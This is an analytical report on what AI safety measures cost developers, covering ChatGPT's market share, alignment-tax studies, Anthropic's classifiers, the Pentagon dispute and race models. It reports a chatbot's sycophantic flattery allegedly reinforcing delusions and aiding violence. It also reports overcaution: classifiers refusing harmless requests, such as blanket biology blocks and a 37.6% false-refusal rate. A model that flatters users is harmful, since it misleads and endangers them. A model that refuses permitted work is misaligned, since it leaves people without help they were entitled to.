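But ChatGPT lost share mostly because its rivals grew. It had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, while visits to all seven chatbots rose by 27%. If ChatGPT had kept all its visits, its share would still have dropped from 73.1% to about 57.1%, compared with the actual 56.6%. One in five people who use AI apps uses several, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026), so many people probably added Gemini or Claude without leaving ChatGPT. A colder model could still have prevented ChatGPT from growing.

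ChatGPT's traffic fell to about 5.5 billion visits in April 2026, roughly 11% below the previous October, and then recovered. OpenAI retired GPT-4o during this period, but the 0.1% of users affected could hardly account for a drop that large.

### Quality, distribution, price or publicity?

Better models seem to explain part of Gemini's rise. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, briefly took the Gemini app to the top of the app store in late summer 2025. In November, Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on Arena, and Gemini's share of app downloads rose after the release (Muppidi, *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*). Claude's visits rose 24% in October 2026, just after Anthropic released three models in about two weeks. But new releases also bring publicity, so a jump after a launch does not prove that people noticed better answers.

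EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* puts more emphasis on where people come across a chatbot. Google has a real advantage from putting Gemini into Search, Gmail, Android and Chrome, but this cannot explain why Gemini's share of web visits fell in each of the four months after June 2026, or why Claude grew so fast without its own operating system or search engine.

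Model quality alone does not seem to explain a chatbot's popularity, which varies between countries. In September 2026, Gemini had 44.8% of visits in Italy but only 12.5% in Australia, although Google offers largely the same models in both. Android use does not fully explain the differences either, since nearly all phones in India run Android and Gemini had 20.2% of visits there.

Price is the hardest cause to assess, because all the leading chatbots have free versions. DeepSeek's free chatbot had 12.1% of visits after its much-publicised launch in early 2025 and about a third of that share by October, so being free was not enough to keep users. Publicity can also hurt a company. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 set off a campaign to quit ChatGPT, and Claude's visits more than doubled between February and March.

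The public data can't separate these causes because new models, new places to find them and bursts of news arrived together, and nobody assigned them at random. Market shares therefore can't show how much consumers' choice of chatbot depends on quality. OpenAI's A/B tests could, but the company has not published numerical results from them.

### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Making a chatbot more agreeable can also be expensive. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June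 and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. It says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, compared with the two hours that Character.AI reported for its users.

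Dozens of private suits are also under way. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Raine, a California teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself. Seven more suits in November alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In September 2026, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 more, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents them.

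The plaintiffs still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. OpenAI and some others argue that it is unclear how much chatbots contribute to mental illness and whether the people affected would have fallen ill anyway. The testers' doubts about HH could help the plaintiffs, but those doubts were about the April 2025 update, and some of the claims are about the original release a year earlier.

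*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children on its platforms. That was about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The same share of OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion would be about $4.5 billion. OpenAI may pay much less because far fewer states have sued it, although the private suits against it involve many deaths.

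The 5% rise in daily users that OpenAI wanted in late 2025 would add at most about $2.5 billion a year in revenue at the same run rate. The gain would be much smaller in practice, because most users pay nothing and part of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses. A large settlement could wipe out several years of such gains. An A/B test would measure the extra visits but not the lawsuits, which come months or years later.

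### Safer models that people use less

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, so by test scores the alignment tax was zero or negative. But making the model safer also meant that people came back less often and felt less attached to it, which benchmarks could not detect. A company that approves updates according to return visits will treat less flattery as a loss of quality, even if users are better off.

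OpenAI could survive this loss. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, more than when Turley raised concerns. But OpenAI accepted the loss only in part. It withdrew HH after a public outcry, kept the somewhat sycophantic GG for another three months, and brought back GPT-4o when paying customers asked for it. Its later work on warmer styles suggests that it can recover much of the lost appeal without flattery, though outsiders can't check how much.

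Whether a company wants to limit heavy use also depends on how it earns money. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats for six hours a day costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, so the company saves money if the heavy user cuts back and keeps the subscription. With advertising, every extra minute can bring in revenue, and if that revenue exceeds the cost of computing, the company has a reason to keep its heaviest users talking. These are the people a safety measure most needs to reach. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have caused them.

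## What safety measures cost in language models

OpenAI paid for a less flattering chatbot with fewer return visits. Most safety measures have costs that are easier to measure, and these take five main forms:

- Lower benchmark scores. Researchers give a model the same tests before and after safety training and compare the results.
- False refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Researchers send the model requests they know to be harmless, or take a random sample of real traffic, and count the refusals.
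- Extra computing power. Engineers work out what it costs to serve the same requests with and without the measure.
- Delay in answering. Engineers time how long a user waits for the first word and for the whole answer.
- Later release. This is the time between the day a model could have gone on sale and the day it did. Outsiders usually have to guess the earlier date.

Developers can sometimes make up for a safer model's lower scores by using more computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The model writes several answers to a task, and the developer keeps the best one. Writing two answers every time takes 100% more computing power. Writing four answers for one task in ten takes 30% more (Leike says 40%, which counts all four answers as extra). This works only if the developer can tell which answer is best.

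### The alignment tax and InstructGPT

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a possible conflict between making an AI reliably try to do what its user wants and making it as capable as possible.

Three years later, Christiano co-wrote *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which reported an early measurement. The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of web pages. OpenAI trained it further, much as it later trained ChatGPT's updates, using example answers written by contractors and a reward signal from a second model that had learned to predict how contractors ranked answers. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

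The training lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size, to the full-size GPT-3. A model that small costs far less to run, so alignment training brought a large net benefit for people who wanted instructions followed.

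The result is stronger evidence about helpfulness than about safety, because contractors mostly rewarded InstructGPT for doing what people asked, and refusing means not doing it. InstructGPT did become safer in some ways. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, and in tasks such as summarising it made up information 21% of the time instead of 41%. But Leike points out that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter limits than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and became less widely used, although the products also differed in other ways.

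Researchers still disagree about whether the term "safety tax" implies a loss of performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning score, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. InstructGPT supports that approach because it would have looked worse than the model it replaced if judged by benchmark scores alone.

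### Lost accuracy in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning training had made it much better at maths and science, but had also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

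The researchers trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every response in DirectRefusal had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the responses in SafeChain contained long reasoning. They then tested the model on maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and science (GPQA).

| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
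|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Scores fell by an average of about 7 points with SafeChain and about 31 with DirectRefusal. The AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 questions, so a ten-point drop means three more wrong answers.

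The drop in scores also varied between models. On GPQA, SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by 1 point. It lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points without making it any safer. SafeChain's responses came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write anyway. But the DeepSeek model's safety also improved less than s1.1-32B's.

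Other researchers have looked for safety methods that reduce performance less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning fixed during safety training. According to the 2025 survey, a slight loss in performance remained even after some of these fixes.

A seven-point loss on the Artificial Analysis index would put a commercial model about four months behind. Commercial developers probably lose much less than that. Huang and colleagues trained their model for safety in 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, after the rest of its training, and did nothing to preserve its maths skills. They call this a simplified version of what companies do. DeepSeek, by contrast, says it trained R1 for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the last stage. OpenAI's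 experience with InstructGPT suggests that mixing in other training data prevents most of the damage.

Direct evidence would require a developer to publish full test results for the same commercial model with and without safety training. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, to find out how dangerous the models could be. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the finished model, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

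### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with weapons of mass destruction. The prototype was very hard to defeat, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for a commercial product.

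An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with free and paying users, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero or much higher. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost, which the researchers estimated by applying the cost per token to a random sample of real requests.

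The refusal rate was low partly because the team chose to limit it. They set the classifiers to catch as many attacks as possible while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false refusals on one set of ordinary conversations and at most 5 points on other requests. The 0.38-point increase therefore came with as much protection as Anthropic could get under these low limits. To catch more attacks with the same classifiers, a developer would have to refuse more harmless requests.

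Screening can also delay the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, and a filter that had to read the finished answer would make the user wait that long for the first word. Anthropic's classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it and stops the model if the score gets too high. This avoids most of the wait, but a user may see the start of an answer before the classifier cuts it off.

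The compute needed for classifiers fell quickly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an intermediate version that evaluated each answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but added 50% to the compute required. The final system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes little extra compute because the model already produces that activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. It adds about 1% to the compute required, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of live use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper about this system, reports that it uses a fortieth of the intermediate version's compute.

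The average rate of false refusals can be low even when the rate in one field is high. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added noticeably more false refusals on chemistry questions. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on requests to assess biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. Sonnet 5 refused only slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8 (83% against 76%), so most of its extra false refusals added little protection.

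### One model with and without safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was sold to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other topics. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, went only to selected partners. When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it.

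The two forms have identical parameters, so comparing their scores shows how much the added safeguards lower performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software problems, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 80.3%, a difference that is probably noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line environment, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 88%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts, the classifiers fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

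If the other attempts went equally well, the success rate in the affected ones fell by about 18 points, much more than the overall gap of 5.3 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The classifiers may have fired mostly on tasks where Mythos 5 had a big lead, or switching models in the middle of a task may itself lower the success rate. Fable 5 kept only about 30% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test.

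According to Anthropic, the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate of the efficient classifiers, although a session can contain many requests and some of the blocked requests were dangerous. The new classifiers were much broader because the model could do more harm. Better engineering reduces the burden of a given filter, but more capable models may need broader filters, so the total burden can still rise.

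Anthropic accepted many of these false alarms in order to release Fable 5 sooner. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly go through, but professional biology research still doesn't. Anthropic reports that the successor, Fable 5.1, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its classifiers still fire more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5.

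Anthropic gave a few partners Claude Mythos Preview, its first model at this level, in April 2026, according to Data Science Dojo. It released that level of capability to everyone only in June, when it considered its safeguards strong enough (Anthropic). At the index's average pace of 1.7 points a month, that two-month delay was worth about 3.4 points. Yet Anthropic evidently kept first place, since Fable 5 came out four points ahead of the next-best model on the index, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

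Safety measures can also have a drawback for business customers that benchmarks don't measure. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of misuse (Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*). This could put off companies with strict confidentiality rules.

### How users react to refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public records of conversations to measure how much refusals matter to users, which a count of refusals doesn't show. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a borderline request one day and refuse it the next. Kireyev compared whether users who sent nearly identical requests went on to send another message, adjusting for the content and riskiness of each request.

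The study covered 15 models, some of them in two groups of users. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal clearly lowered the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer, so the study adjusted for this. For Koala-13b, the adjustment reduced the apparent effect from 21 points to 3.

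The effect shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17 points in the March 2023 version to 10 in the January 2024 one. It also depended on the users. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal among general users but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests.

These figures measure whether a conversation continued, which is very different from whether a customer cancelled. The records come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and every request showed at least a slight sign of risk. Another message also isn't always a good sign, since in one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

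Votes show a stronger reaction. Stefan Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Kireyev reports that answers won 36% of the time on average, but ethical refusals won only 8%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the kinds of request that lead to refusals. If the same gap holds for harmless requests, wrongly refusing an extra 0.5% of them would lower a model's win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Losing half a point on the benchmark index had about the same effect in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena.

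A developer can reduce the damage by changing how the model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of about 480 people, found that participants reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers that leave out the dangerous details. Passing a request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, probably also annoys people less than refusing it.

### Do published figures understate the cost?

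*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it reduces model quality only slightly. The figures developers publish therefore come mostly from measures whose effect was small enough for them to release. Measures that made a model much worse may never have been released, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there were.

Results can also be missing for the tasks where safety measures reduce performance most. Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can recreate a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block that kind of task. An average of the published scores leaves out this loss.

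Anthropic has published some unflattering figures, including the prototype's 44% refusal rate and the lower score on Terminal-Bench. Academic researchers may be inclined to overstate the loss, since a large safety tax makes a more interesting paper and gives a new remedy more to fix. Safety training probably lowers the performance of commercial models by much less than the 7 to 31 points that Huang and colleagues found, but the figures for classifiers are a poor guide to how much, because classifiers leave the model itself unchanged.

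### A three-point loss for three kinds of customer

A three-point loss puts a leading model about 1.8 months behind only if the loss is in its overall score on the Artificial Analysis index. With equal weighting, a three-point loss on one of the index's eight tests would lower the overall score by less than 0.4 points, or about a week of progress.

A coding customer who pays for the best model could experience the full loss. If an agent completes 77% of its tasks instead of 80%, failures rise from 20 to 23 in every 100, so programmers have 15% more failed tasks to sort out. Anthropic's best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by only 2.5 points between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, so a three-point loss would have cancelled that improvement.

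A leading model is usually far better than necessary for a customer who sorts emails or translates product descriptions. Losing three points matters to that customer only if the model falls below the standard they need. A consumer would hardly notice the loss, since a three-point gap moves an even split of Arena votes to about 49 to 51.

### Paying for 20% more computing

The company in the earlier example makes $40 of profit on $100 of revenue and spends $30 on serving requests. A safety measure that needs 20% more computing would add $6 to its costs and cut its profit by 15%. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have cost it about $7, and the 2026 version would cost it about 30 cents.

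The company could raise its prices by 6% instead. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), so the new prices would be $10.60 and $53. A coding customer who spends $1,000 a month would pay $60 more, which is little compared with a programmer's salary. A customer with routine tasks has more reason to consider other providers. Among companies hosting the same open-weight model, a 6% higher price was associated with about 6% to 7% fewer tokens.

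Leike wrote that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive because developers can switch models so easily. That now looks too pessimistic for many business customers, who have been slow to switch. With the costs above, 10% more computing would also raise the price by only 3%.

Consumers on free plans or flat fees don't pay more when a safety measure uses more computing, so the company bears the cost. Character.AI spent roughly $6 million a month on computing, so a 20% increase would have been $1.2 million a month, more than a fifth of its revenue. A developer with no spare chips can't just pay for the extra computing and has to serve fewer requests. If each request takes 20% more computing, the same chips can serve only 83% as many requests, and the developer loses the other 17% of its potential sales.

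### One refusal in 200

At a false refusal rate of 0.5%, a model refuses 500,000 of every 100 million harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, according to claudekit, a third-party site about Claude. If all customers paid by the token, refused requests were of average size, and nobody resent them, refusing 0.5% of requests would cost Anthropic about $400 million a year at its October 2026 run rate. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers would send the request to another Claude model.

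Coding agents are the most exposed to refusals because each task takes many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of a refusal, 22% of tasks will meet at least one. If the chance is 0.05%, 2.5% will. Real refusals are concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most programmers would see almost none, while those who work on security software could see them constantly. A fallback model lets the agent continue after a refusal, though perhaps less well.

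A customer who summarises a million documents a month would get 5,000 refusals. At 2.25 cents per document, the price in the GPT-5 example, the job costs $22,500. Having an employee handle each refused document at a cost of $2 would add $10,000, or 44%. Sending the refused documents to a second model at the same price as the first would add only about $113. For routine work, false refusals are therefore a small problem for a customer with a backup model.

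A consumer who sends ten harmless requests a day would get one or two false refusals a month. If the effects Kireyev found apply to these requests, that user would abandon one extra conversation every four months to two years. A nursing student who asks about drug doses every evening could get refusals far more often, and might well cancel a subscription that the average user would keep.

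## Costs borne by one developer and costs borne by all

Customers who are dissatisfied with a developer's safety measure can switch to a rival that leaves it out, unless every developer has added it. In 2026, Anthropic alone bore the costs of keeping its strongest models from most customers and of refusing terms that the Pentagon wanted. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for limits that would apply to all leading developers.

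### Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for a model that customers couldn't buy. It gave the model to a group of partners called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon's cloud business, so they could fix flaws in their software first. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary, and pointed out in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

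Since June, Anthropic has sold Fable models to everyone and kept the Mythos versions for approved organisations. It did the same with version 5.1 in September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, and after that some sales to customers in security and biology.

Its revenue still grew quickly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026, a fivefold rise over a period that included the first weeks of the restriction. The run rate then reached $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October.

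### The Pentagon contract

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply-Chain Risk Blacklist*, Anthropic refused to change its usage policy to allow what it called mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said Claude would not be safe or reliable for either. The Pentagon denied that it planned such uses. In early March 2026, it declared Anthropic a risk to the US supply chain, using a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the designation endangered a $200 million contract.

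The whole contract was worth about 1% of a year's revenue for Anthropic, based on its reported run rate of $19 billion at the time. The indirect losses could have been much larger. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Work for the Pentagon made up only hundreds of millions of that. The rest depended on how many other customers would leave because they read the designation broadly.

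Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law did not support this. Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts.

A loss of $2 billion would have been more than 10% of the run rate in March, but a smaller share of revenue for the whole year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and it projected $10.9 billion for the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If it met that projection and revenue then continued at July's pace for the rest of the year, its 2026 revenue would be about $48 billion, and the loss would be about 4% of that.

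Anthropic accepted only part of this cost. It chose to risk the contract, but it sued to overturn the designation, and a company asking a court for protection has reason to stress how badly it could suffer. After a federal judge ruled against the designation, a Pentagon official said that it still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

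### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One of the risks is the dispute with the Pentagon. Another is that Anthropic's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

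In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic downplays in the filing both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to Mowshowitz, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow its research unless the whole industry does. He also says it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. By that account, a safety measure that slows research threatens the whole business, while a filter that costs 1% of revenue is a minor expense.

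Anthropic could survive a large one-off cost. It had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Why growth doesn't prove the choices were cheap

Anthropic's growth shows that it could survive these choices, but not how much it would have earned without them. If the restrictions had cost it 10% of its sales in May, its run rate without them would have been $52 billion instead of $47 billion. Either figure would have looked like very fast growth. Business spending on AI more than quadrupled in 2026, which could hide even larger losses.

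The restrictions could also have cost Anthropic very little. If the company was short of chips that spring, wider sales of Mythos Preview would have taken computing power from customers already paying for other models. Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals, since Fable 5 still led the Artificial Analysis index when the model came out in June. A developer in third place might have lost many more customers by waiting two months.

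Some people in the industry argue that safety pays for itself. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's newsletter, calls safety a capability and "not a tax on it". The best evidence that a reputation for safety attracts customers is the jump in visits to Claude's website during the campaign to quit ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. But most visitors to a chatbot pay nothing, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave defence contractors a reason to stop using Claude. The campaign's supporters were also rewarding a highly public refusal. Customers are unlikely to reward a classifier they never hear about, and a user whose request it wrongly blocks may only see a worse product.

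### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how competition can push developers to neglect safety. The model works as follows:

1. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
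3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e ("enmity") measures how much worse it is to lose than to win.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level slightly, by an amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Each extra win is worth e × s, because the outcome would have been equally safe if a rival had won. But the team is also less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one race in n. The gain and the loss balance when e × s / μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

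s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are two teams and μ is 2 instead of 1, the teams can differ more in capability, so cutting safety is less likely to change who wins, and both choose full safety.

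The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If all the capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, because with any more safety the second team would cut its own and overtake it. In the example with two teams, the average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. By this logic, Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview in April because it was ahead, and would have found this harder in late November, when its best model and OpenAI's had the same capability score.

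Unlike the race model, the real market has no single finish line, and a developer that falls behind loses customers gradually. Some safety work also makes an AI model more useful, as InstructGPT showed, whereas in the race model all safety work slows the team down.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the safety tax in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, using a related model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers were identical, raising the price of computing power made them safer only if extra spending raised performance faster than it raised safety, so a cost that all developers share doesn't automatically make them safer. Subsidising a developer that was much more concerned about safety than its rivals reduced the danger, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more concerned often increased it.

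### A developer's safety budget

Race models explain why developers might invest too little in safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and will choose the measures that reduce risk most within that limit.

In an invented example, a developer will give up 2% of its model's usefulness and can choose from three measures:

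| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% |
| B | 1% | 10% |
| C | 2% | 25% |

The developer chooses A and B, which together remove up to 40% of the risk. Researchers could improve on this by halving the cost of C, so that A and C fit the budget. They could also persuade the developer to raise its budget to 4%, which would pay for all three.

Redwood thinks this model fits two situations. In one, the developer shares the researchers' concerns but has to hurry because a less careful rival is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but makes concessions to people who understand it, such as valued employees who might quit. Those people can choose what to ask for, so they ask for the measures that do the most good for the cost.

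Redwood's budget model fails when the pressure comes from people with other priorities. A regulator might insist on measure C because it is easy to check from outside. The developer would then spend its whole budget on C and remove 25% of the risk instead of 40%. Redwood expects this to be common, and suggests that people who want safer AI should then also ask which measures they can get a company to adopt. A measure's cost to the company, its popularity, and how easily outsiders can verify it all affect this. Meta's 0.15% guardrail for fighting scam ads looks like a budget of the kind Redwood describes, but its response to Taiwan's verification rule does not, because Taiwan chose the measure and fined violations.

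The model is also a poor fit for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The company ruled out two uses altogether, and there is no sign that it first compared the cost of doing so with the cost of other ways to reduce risk.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, signed an agreement with President Trump that the administration calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

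The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each must now set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for standards on internal controls and for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

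These commitments are cheap. If the team and the auditor cost Anthropic $100 million a year, that would be about 0.12% of its run rate in October. The commitments also don't make any model worse, so they put the companies at little disadvantage to rivals that haven't signed. That would change if an auditor found a serious problem and fixing it meant weakening or delaying a model.

### Limits on capability

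OpenAI's proposal could cost developers far more. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

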